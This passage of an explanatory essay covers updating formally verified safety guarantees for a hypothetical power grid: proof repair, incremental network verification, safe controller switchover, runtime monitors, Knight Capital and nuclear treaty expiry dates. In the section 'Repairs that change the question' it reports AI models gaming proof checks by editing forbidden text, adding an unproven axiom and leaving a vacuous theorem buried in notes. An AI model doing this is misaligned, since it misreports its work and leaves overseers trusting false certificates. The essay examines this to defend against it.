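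This works only if each part has a fixed guarantee that the other parts can rely on. The proof for the grid's batteries might guarantee 60 megawatts for four hours, and the rest of the proof would use that guarantee without mentioning the batteries' chemistry. The operator could then install a different kind of battery and re-verify only that part. seL4's layers work similarly. The faster message route mainly affected the part of the proof about the C code and had little effect on the part about the kernel's design.

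Klein and Kolanski warn that a change that breaks such a guarantee can require a lot of work, and that some features, such as running on several processor cores, can't be isolated behind one. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) gives an example. To show that programs can't pass secrets through the timing of their operations, researchers had to record which memory addresses the kernel touches. Steps that previously only read data would now also change the record, which could have disrupted proofs throughout the system, so the researchers first developed the new reasoning in a separate model. The grid would have the same problem with the gas pumps that depend on the power they help to generate. If the proof for the power stations guaranteed a steady output whatever happened elsewhere, every part that relied on this guarantee would need to be checked again.

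After every change, seL4's developers run an automatic check that shows which parts of the proof fail, and they record which version of the proof applies to which version of the code. The grid's parties would need a similar record to know whether a certificate covers the controller that is running.

### Repairing a proof step by step

Talia Ringer and colleagues developed tools that repair some broken proofs automatically. One of them, PUMPKIN PATCH (2018), learns from an example. Suppose a lemma about the grid states that the shortfall of power in any hour is at most r + 1 megawatts, where r is a planned limit and the extra 1 allows for inaccurate meters. The operator installs better meters, so the engineers prove a stronger lemma, with a limit of r. Forty later proofs cite the lemma and expect to find r + 1. They all fail, although everything they claim is still true. The repair goes like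 this:

1. An engineer mends one of the forty by hand, by adding the step "if the shortfall is at most r, it is at most r + 1".
2. The tool compares the old proof with the mended one and isolates the added step.
3. It generalises the step so that it no longer mentions the shortfall: for any x and y, if x ≤ y, then x ≤ y + 1.
4. The engineers use this patch in the other 39 proofs, and the proof checker tests each result.

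A later tool, PUMPKIN Pi (2021), handles changes in how a program represents the same information, such as when the grid's engineers store the list of generators in a different format.

The example works because the new lemma implies the old one. If the meters had turned out worse than expected, the engineers might have had to weaken the lemma from r + 1 to r + 3. No general patch can turn "at most r + 3" into "at most r + 1". Some of the forty results may still hold because they didn't need the tighter bound, but others may now be false, so someone has to examine each one.

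### Repairs by language models

AI systems have recently made routine repairs much faster. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a 6,657-line teaching operating-system kernel. The researchers directed the agents closely, and the agents wrote nearly 1.3 million lines of specifications and proofs in 102 days, using subscriptions that cost less than $3,000.

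The proof is about the compiled program, so any change to the source code moves memory addresses and breaks large parts of the proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated the kernel 26 times and could measure the repair in 25 cases. The median repair took 35 minutes and two instructions from a person. The slowest took 12.2 hours. The update in that case added a check to the code, which changed the specification, and also moved most of the kernel's addresses.

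They also changed their equivalent of the world model, a formal description of the processor, three times. Repairing the proofs took 0.8, 1.7 and 10.9 hours. They found some errors in the wider hardware model only when they compared it with working systems. Their model of the disk, for example, carried out requests in order, but an emulated disk sometimes reordered them. They corrected the model and then the proofs that depended on it.

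The 35 minutes should not be compared with the person-year that seL4's reply capabilities took, because most of the xv6 updates were mechanical and the figures cover only the agents' time, not the researchers' years of expertise. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also found that changing existing specifications was the slowest part of the project, because each change affected many files and often exposed another problem. Agents sometimes spent days adding lemmas without getting closer to a proof, until the researchers stopped them and described the goal more precisely.

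Success rates vary with the task. Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026), in *CAPRI*, gave language models twelve broken proofs and tried five ways of organising the repair, with three attempts at each combination. Of the 180 attempts, 138 produced a valid repair. Asking the model once succeeded in 22 of 36 attempts, and the best method that allowed retries succeeded in 32. Mandiga and Li tested smaller models that specialise in proofs, which proved at most 16.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks in five tries. These models' proofs still worked after code was moved in 13 to 27 per cent of cases, more often than the benchmark's own proofs did, but editing one name repaired fewer of their failures.

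### Repairs that change the question

An AI system can also make a proof succeed by changing what it proves. In the CAPRI experiment, the proof checker accepted 144 repairs, but in six of them the model had altered text it was not allowed to change. Woodcock and colleagues caught these with a separate program that compares each repair with a list of permitted edits. When they let the model edit only the body of the proof, it made no forbidden changes and succeeded in 29 of 36 attempts, compared with 31 for the corresponding method that gave it access to the whole file.

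Kaashoek and Zeldovich had similar trouble. One agent could not complete a proof because of a kernel bug it had not noticed, so it modified the kernel and added an *axiom*, a statement the checker accepts without proof. Later, a theorem about crash recovery turned out to be empty because it assumed the computer started with a fresh disk after every crash. An agent had recorded this in a long design document, but the researchers did not read that part until much later.

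This is more dangerous for the grid's parties than a failed proof. If the operator's AI system repairs the certificate by assuming that storms never last more than six hours, the checker will accept it. The hospitals need control over the text of the specification and the world model, and over a list of every axiom. They could store a fingerprint of each, as a flexHEG chip would for its firmware, and reject any certificate that refers to different versions.

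Reviewers would not have to read the proof. The main xv6 theorem, about what appears on the user's screen, depends on about 4,600 lines of definitions and a separate 21,000-line model of the processor. A few experts can review that much, but nobody will read a million lines of proof after every amendment.

### Neural networks: reusing the search

A verifier usually checks a neural network by calculating ranges of numbers, and there are no lemmas for an engineer to repair. The verifier takes a range of possible inputs, calculates the resulting range for every unit in the network, and checks whether the output can exceed a limit. Many networks use *ReLU* units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. When a unit's input could be positive or negative, the verifier can get a more precise answer by treating the two cases separately.

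For example, suppose a tiny network takes the error x in a demand forecast, between −1 and 1, and outputs ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Its specification limits the output to 1.5. Each term is at most 1, so the verifier first estimates a maximum of 2, which is too high. It then splits the problem by the sign of x. The second term is zero if x is zero or positive, and the first is zero if x is negative, so the output is at most 1 in both cases and the network meets its specification. For a realistic network, the verifier may have to split thousands of times, which produces a large tree of cases, and much of the work is finding useful splits.

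Suppose the operator then retrains the network, and the output becomes 1.1 × ReLU(x) + 0.9 × ReLU(−x). An incremental verifier skips the first estimate and checks the two final cases directly. Their limits are now 1.1 and 0.9, so the new network passes too.

Shubham Ugare and colleagues built a verifier of this kind, IVAN, in 2023. It reuses the old tree but removes splits that didn't help. On average, it verified changed image classifiers 2.4 times as fast as starting from scratch, and a set of small networks that help aircraft avoid collisions 3.8 times as fast. Their 2022 tool, FANC, reuses intermediate results instead. It stores regions of values in the middle of a network from which the output is sure to be acceptable. Once FANC has confirmed such a region for the changed network, it can stop early whenever an input leads there. This made verification up to 4.1 times as fast.

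These gains would shorten a month of verification to between one and two weeks. They don't make it possible to verify a network that was already far too large, and the networks in these tests were tiny compared with a modern language model. The changes were also small, such as storing the network's numbers less precisely or deleting the least important ones. After extensive retraining, the old tree may be of little use in verifying the new network.

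### When the specification changes instead

Most of this research keeps the specification fixed and changes the network, whereas an amendment by the grid's parties would often change the specification and keep the network. The toy network suggests that a verifier could then save even more work. Suppose the parties lower the limit for the retrained network from 1.5 to 1.05. The case with a maximum of 0.9 still passes, so the verifier only has to check the other one. It finds that x = 1 gives an output of 1.1, so the network breaks the new limit and needs retraining. To save this work, the parties would have to keep the tree and the upper bound calculated for each case, since a certificate that records only "pass" doesn't show how far each case was below the old limit.

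If the parties add a clause about another output, such as the supply to the care homes, the verifier may need new splits, but the ranges it calculated inside the network remain valid because they depend on the network and its inputs, not on the limit. If the parties instead correct the world model, for example because forecast errors can reach 1.5 rather than 1, all the ranges may be too narrow.

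Chih-Hong Cheng and Rongjie Yan studied networks that receive inputs outside the range for which engineers verified them, and gave conditions under which only a small part of the network needs a new analysis. They tried the approach on a model car. In 2022 Marc Fischer and colleagues showed how a verifier can share intermediate results between different inputs and kinds of disturbance, with the network unchanged. Neither group studied a specification that several parties had renegotiated. A blackout limit that depends on probabilities over a year is also much harder to check than the output of one network.

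### Changing the world model and its proof together

In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) propose planning for changes to the world model from the start. A *verification-preserving model update* takes a model and a program that constructs its safety proof, and returns a new model and a program that constructs the new model's proof. The controller may change to suit the new model, but the safety property stays the same.

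The simplest update replaces an unknown quantity with a measured one. A car moving at v metres per second, with brakes that slow it by B metres per second every second, needs more than v²/(2B) metres to stop before an obstacle. At 20 metres per second, that is 40 metres if B is 5 and 50 metres if B is 4. The original proof covers any value of B, so when engineers measure the brakes, the update inserts their value into the model and the proof, and no one has to find a new argument. Other updates add random disturbances or let an obstacle move, and adjust the controller's safety margins to match.

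The grid's parties could ask for a proof of this general kind. Suppose the verifier shows that, if the chance of a severe storm in a given winter is s, the yearly blackout risk is at most 0.2 + 2s in 10,000. At s = 0.3, this gives the certified 0.8. If meteorologists raise their estimate to 0.35, the parties can calculate the new bound of 0.9 at once. They also know that the certificate will no longer be enough if s rises above 0.4, so they can negotiate about that case in advance.

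Fulton and Platzer also let a system start with several candidate models. It takes only actions that are safe in all of them, and as it runs, it discards any model that its observations contradict. They prove that the system stays safe as long as one of the original models is accurate. In simulations of a car's cruise control, the system had no collisions during training and avoided 204 more crashes over 1,000 runs than an earlier method.

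The assumption that one of the candidate models is accurate is demanding. If none of the grid's candidates includes gas pressure, discarding the bad ones won't help. A single observation also rarely rules out a model that predicts probabilities. If severe storms come in 30 per cent of winters, there is still a 17 per cent chance of five winters in a row without one. Each time the system discards a model, it may gain permission to do things that were forbidden under that model. This loosens the terms without a vote, so the parties should decide beforehand how much evidence it takes to discard a model.

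Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, suggests continuing verification while an AI system learns. A system whose safety margin became too small would collect more data or reject a risky update. This is a research proposal without results so far. Ammann's plans for ARIA's software are at a similar stage. Her 2026 thesis describes a database that would accept certain changes only with a proof, and she wants it to keep failed attempts and counterexamples as well as successful certificates. If the hospitals asked for a ceiling of 0.5 in 10,000, negotiators could use this record to see whether anyone had already tried to prove it and where the attempt had failed.

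### Approving changes in advance

Even if a new proof takes only an hour, the parties may need months to approve it. Medical device regulators have the same problem with AI software that manufacturers want to retrain regularly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses this problem with *predetermined change control plans*. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to use these plans in December 2022, and the agency finalised its guidance on them for AI devices two years later.

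A maker submits the plan with the device. The plan describes the changes the maker intends to make, the data and tests it will use for each one, the results a changed device must achieve, and the risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. For software that looks for strokes in brain scans, a plan might allow retraining on scans from more hospitals, provided the new version misses no more strokes than a stated limit. If a version fails its tests, the maker may not release it under the plan.

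An early example is Caption Guidance, which helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it with such a plan in February 2020, before the new law. By early 2025 the agency had authorised more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices, but only a small share had a plan. Makers have to predict their changes in enough detail for the FDA to judge them, which may not be worth the effort for a company that seldom updates its software.

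The plans do not cover a change in the device's intended use, so the maker of the stroke software could not use its plan to make the software look for tumours. A substantial change to the plan itself generally needs a new application too, so a maker can't use a plan to give itself more freedom. The FDA relies on tests with patient data, which do not prove that the device is safe in every case they missed.

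On the grid, the three parties could let the operator retrain the controller at any time, as long as the checker accepted a certificate that the risk was at most 1 in 10,000 under the current world model. The plan would also need conditions for installing the new controller on a live network. Any change to the risk ceiling, the world model or the plan would go back to all three parties. The discovery of the flood plain would also go to them, because it would undermine the world model that every pre-approved certificate relied on.

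The parties should compare each new controller with a fixed standard rather than with the previous controller. If the plan allowed each version to be up to 0.1 in 10,000 riskier than the last, ten updates could raise the certified risk from 0.8 to 1.8 in 10,000 even though each one passed. American law guards against a similar problem. A maker seeking clearance for a new device by comparing it with an older one must use the version that the FDA reviewed, without the changes made later under a plan.

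## Replacing one verified controller with another while the system runs

Once a new controller has its certificate, the grid's parties still have to put it in charge of a network they can't switch off. The *switchover*, the period when one verified policy replaces another in a running system, can be dangerous even if both policies are safe.

### A battery at 30 per cent

For example, a battery might supply a hospital during power cuts. The old specification requires the battery to hold at least 20 per cent of its full charge while the mains supply works, and an amendment raises this minimum to 50 per cent. When the new controller is ready, the battery is at 30 per cent, which satisfies the old rule but not the new one. It gains 10 percentage points an hour, so it will take two hours to comply.

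The new controller's proof probably starts from a charge of at least 50 per cent and shows that the charge will stay at or above that level, so it doesn't cover what the controller would do at 30 per cent. The controller might charge the battery, or it might draw so much power at the evening peak that it overloads the hospital's supply line. The old controller's proof does cover 30 per cent, but that controller could leave the battery there indefinitely or let it fall to 20.

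The two hours therefore need their own specification. The parties might require that the charge stays above 20 per cent and reaches 50 within three hours, without overloading the line. They would also need an exception for a power cut, when the hospital must be able to drain the battery and finish the switchover another day.

In general, a new policy should take over only in a state from which its guarantee holds, and the parties need a proof that the old policy, the new one or a temporary one will bring the system safely to such a state. The state includes the controller's memory as well as physical quantities. If the old controller has just sent a command to start a generator and the new controller has no record of the command, the new controller may start a second generator.

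The risk of the switchover also counts towards the yearly ceiling. The grid's certificate leaves 0.2 in 10,000 below the ceiling, so if each switchover adds 0.01 in 10,000, the ceiling allows 20 a year. An operator that retrained its controller every week would add 0.52 in 10,000, bringing the total to 1.32 and exceeding the ceiling of 1 in 10,000, even if every version passed the checker. A plan that approves retraining in advance should therefore also limit the number of switchovers.

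### Two stable controllers that are unstable together

Control engineers have long known that alternating between two stable controllers can produce an unstable system. A toy grid with a northern and a southern half shows how. At each step, controller A removes any imbalance in the north and moves any imbalance in the south to the north, doubling it. Controller B does the same in the opposite direction. The table shows the imbalance in each half, starting from 1 in the north.

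| Step | Only A | Only B | B and A in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 4, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 8 |
| 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 16, 0 |

Either controller alone removes any imbalance within two steps. When they alternate, the imbalance doubles at each step, and after ten steps it is 1,024 times its original size. The usual remedy is to make each controller run for a minimum time before the next switch, here two steps. The grid's parties are unlikely to amend their agreement that often, but an automatic monitor that switches between a main controller and a backup could do so several times a minute.

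### Computing a safe switchover

Nahabedian, Braberman and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic update of discrete event controllers*, describe a way to compute a controller that manages the switchover itself. Engineers supply the old and new specifications, models of the system's surroundings before and after the change, and a *transition requirement*, which limits what may happen in between. The software then looks for a controller that meets four conditions:

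1. The old safety rules hold until the controller declares that it has stopped following them.
2. The new specification holds from the moment the controller declares that it has started.
3. The controller obeys the transition requirement.
4. Once engineers have loaded the new controller, it must eventually stop following the old rules, start following the new ones and make any change of equipment.

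Without the fourth condition, the controller could stay safe by putting off the amendment forever.

The standard transition requirement is that at least one of the two specifications applies at every moment. The battery's controller can meet this by following the old rule while the battery charges, starting to follow the new one at 50 per cent, and only then dropping the old one.

In *Assured Mission Adaptation of UAVs*, Zudaire, Nahabedian and Uchitel (2021) extended the method and tried it on drones. In one example, a drone is carrying packages between three places when its delivery instructions change. It keeps flying while a computer on the ground works out the switchover, so nobody knows where it will be or what it will be carrying when the new controller is ready. The new controller needs a plan for every situation the old one could have reached. If the new instructions also forbid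 carrying three packages at once and the drone already has two, it may have to drop those off under the old instructions before starting on the new ones.

By default, the method drops the old mission's unfinished duties. The drone doesn't have to deliver a package that a customer is still waiting for unless the transition requirement includes that duty. On the grid, the old controller might have let the care homes' batteries run down in the evening because it was due to recharge them by morning. The care homes would want the transition requirement to include that recharge.

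Sometimes the old and new rules can never both hold at once. Zudaire and colleagues describe a patrol drone whose forbidden zone moves from one side of an area to the other. Wherever the drone is, it breaks one of the rules, so the standard transition requirement has no solution. The engineers have to write a third rule for the crossing. In a real flight over 163 map cells, each 10 metres square, this rule let the drone cross between the zones but made it avoid the fixed obstacles from both missions. A laptop took 7.4 seconds to compute the switchover, compared with 0.5 seconds for the original patrol. In the other tests, some of them simulated, computing the switchover took between 1.8 and 36.8 seconds.

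A new world model can also restrict when the handover can happen. When Zudaire and colleagues redrew a drone's map, the drone could switch to the new map only in the few cells that both maps shared. If the grid's engineers add gas pressure to the world model, the new controller will need a measured pressure to start from.

These results concern one vehicle and rules that it either obeys or breaks, not a yearly probability for a whole network. The parties can still borrow the division into three specifications. They should sign the transition requirement together with the amendment, because whoever writes that requirement decides which patients are exposed during the switchover and for how long.

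### A backup for every action

Another approach is to supervise the new controller and take over whenever it is about to do something risky. In the original version, called *Simplex*, engineers prove in advance that a simple backup controller is safe, and a monitor switches to it when the main controller could soon cause a violation. This proof can be hard to find. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the proof with a check while the system runs, so both controllers can be unverified neural networks.

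At every step, the main controller proposes an action. The backup controller works out a plan that begins with that action and ends in a situation that will remain safe. A monitor checks the plan against a model of the system. If the plan passes, the monitor stores it and carries out its first action. If it fails, or the check takes too long, the monitor carries out the next action from the last plan that passed. If there is a safe plan at the start, the monitor always has one in reserve.

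Mehmood and colleagues tested this on simulated F-16 fighters that start on a circle and fly towards its centre. The aircraft used neural networks that compress a collision-avoidance system designed for two aircraft. With three aircraft and no monitor, two came within 175 feet of each other. The monitor required a separation of 1,500 feet, and with it the closest distance was 1,602 feet for three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet for fifteen.

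The guarantee depends on an accurate model and a situation in which the system can stay safe indefinitely. A car can pull over and a drone can land, but the grid has no equivalent. A plan could run the hospitals on their own generators until the fuel ran out, which might give people a few days to intervene.

The monitor also needs a rule it can apply from the start. If it enforced the 50 per cent minimum on a battery at 30 per cent, it would reject every plan, so the parties would still have to write a specification for the two hours of charging.

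### When old and new rules mix

A large system rarely changes all at once, and a mixture of two safe versions may be unsafe. Reitblatt, Foster and colleagues (2012), in *Abstractions for Network Update*, give an example from computer networks. A network must block remote logins by guests and unknown users but let students and staff log in. An entrance device sends each group's traffic through one of three filters:

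| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 | Guests and unknown users; blocks logins | Unknown users; blocks logins |
| Filter 2 | Students | Guests; blocks logins |
| Filter 3 | Staff | Students and staff |

Both versions are secure. But if the operator updates the entrance first, guests can log in through filter 2, which isn't blocking anything yet. If the operator updates filter 2 first, students can't log in. The safe order is to send the students to filter 3, wait until their last messages have left filter 2, turn on blocking in filter 2, and then send the guests to it. For some changes, such as swapping the roles of filters 1 and 3, no order is safe.

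Reitblatt and colleagues solve this with version numbers. The operator first installs the new rules inside the network alongside the old ones. The new rules apply only to *packets* (small units of data) that carry the new version number. The entrance to the network then starts stamping incoming packets with that number, so each packet is handled only by the old rules or only by the new ones. They prove that any requirement on the paths of individual packets that holds before and after the change also holds throughout it, so a verifier has to check only the two versions, not mixtures of them.

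The drawback is that devices must temporarily store both sets of rules. In a test with 192 computers and 48 switching devices, rerouting a fifth of the paths took 266,234 installation commands and as much as doubled the number of rules on a device. When only the affected paths received new rules, the number of commands fell to 123,929 and the extra storage to at most 10 per cent. Sukapuram and Barua (2023) point out in *Enhanced Algorithms for Consistent Network Updates* that the basic method doesn't specify how to detect when the last packet using the old rules has left the network, so the operator can't tell exactly when to delete those rules.

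The grid operator could similarly label each instruction to a generator or battery with the version of the specification it follows, but it couldn't label the electricity itself. The proof also covers each packet separately, whereas the hospitals' safety depends on totals, such as the reserves available across the whole region.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in American listed shares. In the summer of 2012 it updated the software that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the American stock-market regulator, explains what went wrong.

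The new code reused a *flag*, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted the shares already traded, so Power Peg no longer stopped when an order was complete. Knight didn't retest Power Peg after that change.

Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 397 million shares. Knight lost over $460 million.

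Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers began to run Power Peg too.

The SEC found that Knight had no written procedure for installing this software and didn't require anyone to check the technician's work. A double-check could have prevented the event. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but nobody acted on them. Knight didn't compare the orders leaving the software with those entering it, and its limits on financial exposure didn't automatically stop trading. It also lacked guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings.

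Power Peg was broken, so this was not a conflict between two safe programs. But a proof that the new code was correct would not have helped, because the code worked wherever Knight had installed it. The problem was that the same flag had different meanings on different servers. If Knight had given the new orders a marker it had never used before, the eighth server could have rejected them. The grid's parties could also require every device to report a fingerprint of its software before any device acts on the new rules.

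### Fleets that change one at a time

If the grid has 20 battery sites and each may be running either the old or the new controller, there are 2²⁰ possible combinations, just over a million. Switching the sites one at a time in a fixed order reduces this to 21, and a verifier could check each one.

The order in which sites switch controllers can affect safety. Suppose two sites must together hold at least 60 megawatt-hours. The old rules require 40 in the north and 20 in the south, and the new rules reverse these amounts. Switching the north first would reduce the total to 40, which is too low, while switching the south first would raise it to 80, which is wasteful but safe. The site that takes on more should therefore finish charging before the other releases any energy.

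Some devices will also register a change later than others. For computer networks, *Event-Driven Network Programming* (2015) requires the old rules to apply to a packet if no device on its path has registered the event that triggers the change, and the new rules to apply if all of them have. These conditions allow for delays without letting a device that has registered the event keep using the old rules indefinitely.

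A battery site that has lost its connection may miss the change. A flexHEG chip with outdated firmware would stop, but a hospital's battery has to keep running. Until engineers reach the site, the other sites need a certificate that holds even if the disconnected site still follows the old rules.

### Going back

When an update fails, engineers often rely on *rollback*, a return to the previous version. Knight's experience shows that this switchover can itself be dangerous.

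After an amendment that raises the battery's minimum charge from 20 to 50 per cent, the old controller can safely resume at any charge above 50, but it may then let the charge fall to 25, which the new specification forbids. If the amendment instead lowers the minimum from 50 to 20 per cent, everything the old controller was certified to do is still allowed, but the charge may now be 30 per cent, and the old controller's proof doesn't cover starting there. The engineers should therefore compute how to return to the old controller before they start the switchover.

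An operator who can restore the old controller whenever they report a fault can also use rollback to undo a tightening of the specification without the vote the amendment rule requires. A better fallback would be a second controller certified under the new specification. If only the old one is available, permission to use it should expire after a short period, perhaps 48 hours, unless the other parties agree to extend it.

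### When no safe path exists

*Dynamic Update for Synthesized GR(1) Controllers* (Amram, Maoz and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for computing a "bridge-controller" that takes a running system from one specification to another. The method is *complete*, meaning it finds a bridge whenever one exists. If it fails and the model is accurate, the parties know that no bridge exists and that they have to change something other than the search.

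They could wait for an easier moment, such as a mild night when demand is low. They could bring in mobile generators so that the hospitals don't depend on the battery for those two hours. Or they could relax the transition requirement and accept some risk during the switchover, which may be better than keeping the old controller.

After the flood-plain survey, for example, the yearly probability of a long blackout with the old controller could be as high as 0.9 per cent, or about 0.25 in 10,000 per day. An uncertified switchover with a one-off risk of 1 in 10,000 would then add as much risk as four more days with the old controller might. If a safer route would take much longer than that to prepare, and the parties trust the estimate for the switchover, they should go ahead. But the switchover would use up the whole year's ceiling at once, and they may have only hours to decide, so the agreement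 should settle in advance who can approve it and what evidence they need.

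## Nuclear treaties with expiry dates: fixed terms and periodic review

Parties to an agreement may never amend it, even if they know how, because those who benefit from the current terms have no reason to start. They can force a decision by setting an *expiry date*, or sunset clause, after which the agreement lapses unless they renew it. Governments have put expiry dates in several major nuclear agreements, with very different results.

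### What a deadline changes

Suppose the grid's present rule is worth 6 to the operator and 2 to the hospitals, and engineers devise a new one worth 4 to the operator and 5 to the hospitals, raising the total from 8 to 9. If the parties can't pay each other and the present rule is permanent, the operator blocks the change. But if the present rule is about to expire, and having no rule is worth 0 to each, the operator would rather have 4 than nothing, so both accept the new rule.

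The deadline works by changing what happens if talks fail, and they sometimes will. If they fail with probability p, the expected total is 9 × (1 − p), which exceeds the permanent rule's 8 only if p is less than 1/9.

Even that is optimistic, because both sides would also prefer renewing the old rule to getting 0, and the operator will press for renewal. If half of all successful talks end in renewal, a success is worth 8.5 on average, and the deadline is worth having only if talks fail less than one time in 17. Talks become more likely to fail the more firmly each side insists on the outcome it prefers.

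An operator that expects to receive the 6 will want a permanent rule. But when the parties sign, they may not know which of them will receive it. If each has an even chance of getting the 6 or the 2, each expects 4 from a permanent rule. If talks at expiry could end only in the new rule or, with probability p, in nothing, each would expect 4.5 × (1 − p) from a temporary one. Both would then want an expiry date if p was below one in nine.

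### Why governments choose fixed terms

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos models treaties made under this kind of uncertainty in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos, 2001). The states in her model don't know how an agreement will divide its benefits but find out as they gain experience. The greater their uncertainty, the more reason they have to sign for a limited period and then renegotiate. Random variation, which she calls noise, weakens this reason. The grid's parties would learn little about their controller from five calm winters, for example, so a five-year term might end before they knew how well the agreement worked.

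Koremenos later assembled a random sample of 234 agreements registered with the United Nations. In *(Re)discovering the continent* (2016), she reports that the typical agreement has a fixed term. Just over half of environmental agreements do, and over 80 per cent of economic ones. In *Networked Nonproliferation*, Onderco cites an earlier study by Koremenos in which about half of security treaties had a limited duration, on average five years.

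Koremenos argues that when uncertainty is high, states won't sign at all without a fixed term. Her sample can't test this directly, because it contains only agreements that came into force. But fixed terms seem to make agreement easier. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that agreements without a fixed term took twice as long to negotiate. One explanation, which Koremenos (2009) summarises in *The Continent of International Law*, is the political scientist James Fearon's argument that the longer states expect an agreement to last, the more it matters who gets the better deal. Alternatively, governments may give short terms to simple agreements, which would be quick to negotiate anyway.

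*Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that how long states commit themselves depends on the existing laws and institutions between them, as well as on uncertainty. These studies explain why governments choose expiry dates, but they don't address whether the rules improve when the date arrives.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty: 25 years, then permanent

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, bars its members from acquiring nuclear weapons, except for five that already had them. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted it without an end date. Objections came from countries that would have to forgo the weapons. US Embassy Bonn (1967) told Washington that the West German chancellor, Kurt Georg Kiesinger, opposed a treaty of unlimited duration.

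According to Onderco, West German officials feared that the treaty would hold back their industry, and Switzerland did not want to bind itself indefinitely if the nuclear powers failed to disarm. Italy's delegate compared a permanent treaty to an "iron corset" that might burst, and Italy proposed a renewable term, with a right to leave at each renewal on six months' notice. The Soviet Union rejected such an easy exit, and the negotiators settled on 25 years, though West Germany had wanted five to ten. Australia's prime minister objected even to 25 years, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*.

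Article X in UNODA's text of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* required a conference after 25 years, at which a majority of the parties would decide whether to continue the treaty indefinitely or extend it for one or more fixed periods. The article included no option to end the treaty at once and no provision for what would happen if neither choice won a majority.

By the 1995 conference, the European allies had American military protection and no longer objected to a permanent treaty. Much of the opposition now came from developing countries in the Non-Aligned Movement. According to the Acronym Institute, many countries without nuclear weapons saw the reviews and a recurring decision on extension as their only leverage over the nuclear powers. But most of them also needed the treaty for their own security, so they were afraid to use that leverage.

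InDepthNews' *25 years after the indefinite extension of the nuclear non proliferation treaty* lists the proposals for extending the treaty. Indonesia and 13 other countries wanted rolling terms of 25 years. Canada's proposal to make the treaty permanent eventually had 111 sponsors, more than half the parties. The conference made the treaty permanent without a vote.

In return, the nuclear powers accepted a programme of disarmament that included a treaty banning nuclear tests, to be finished by September 1996, negotiations on a treaty covering the material used in bombs, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995*. Governments finished the text of the test ban on time, but it has never entered into force, and they have not concluded a treaty on bomb material. The other countries had given up their deadline in exchange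 for promises, so when progress stalled they had no other deadline with which to apply pressure. If the hospitals ever agree to make the grid's specification permanent, they should insist on receiving what they are owed before they give up the expiry date.

### New START: a deadline that neither side feared enough

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. Like the original START treaty of 1991, it had a fixed term. It took effect in February 2011 for ten years and allowed an extension of up to five. In February 2021 the two governments extended it by the full five years, according to the Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026).

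New START lapsed on 5 February 2026. Russian President Vladimir Putin had proposed that both sides keep to its main limits for another year, but President Donald Trump did not formally reply, Reuters reported in *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US*. Trump wanted a better deal that included China. China refused to negotiate because it has about 600 warheads, while Russia and the United States have roughly 4,000 each.

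*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two governments talked. After the six months had passed, Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026) that Washington had declined to discuss keeping the limits.

In December 2009, the original START treaty had also lapsed before a successor was ready. American inspectors lost access to Russian nuclear bases for over a year, until New START took effect. Both governments wanted a replacement then and were close to one. In 2026, at least one of them seems to have preferred no limits to the limits on offer. In terms of the grid example, the lapse was no longer worth 0 to the United States. It may have been worth more than renewal, in which case the deadline put no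 pressure on the United States.

### The Iran deal: staggered dates and a reversed veto

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to restrict its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Iran insisted that the restrictions be temporary, and the deal provided that Iran would eventually be treated like any other NPT member without nuclear weapons. The United States and its European allies wanted the restrictions to last longer, so the parties compromised by giving each restriction its own term.

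| Restriction on Iran | Duration |
|---|---|
| At most 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium | 10 years |
| Enrichment no higher than 3.67 per cent; stockpile of at most 300 kg | 15 years |
| Monitoring of the production of centrifuge parts | 20 years |
| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years |
| Promise never to seek nuclear weapons | No end date |

Because the expiry dates were staggered, the safeguards would not all have ended at once, and inspections would have continued after the first limits ended. Critics replied that Iran could wait and then legally build a large enrichment industry.

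The deal also had a *snapback* clause that could restore the United Nations sanctions it had lifted. If a participant complained of serious non-compliance, the sanctions would return unless the Security Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so one country could bring the sanctions back, and Iran's allies could not stop it. A veto normally preserves the existing situation, but here the negotiators had made the return of sanctions the default.

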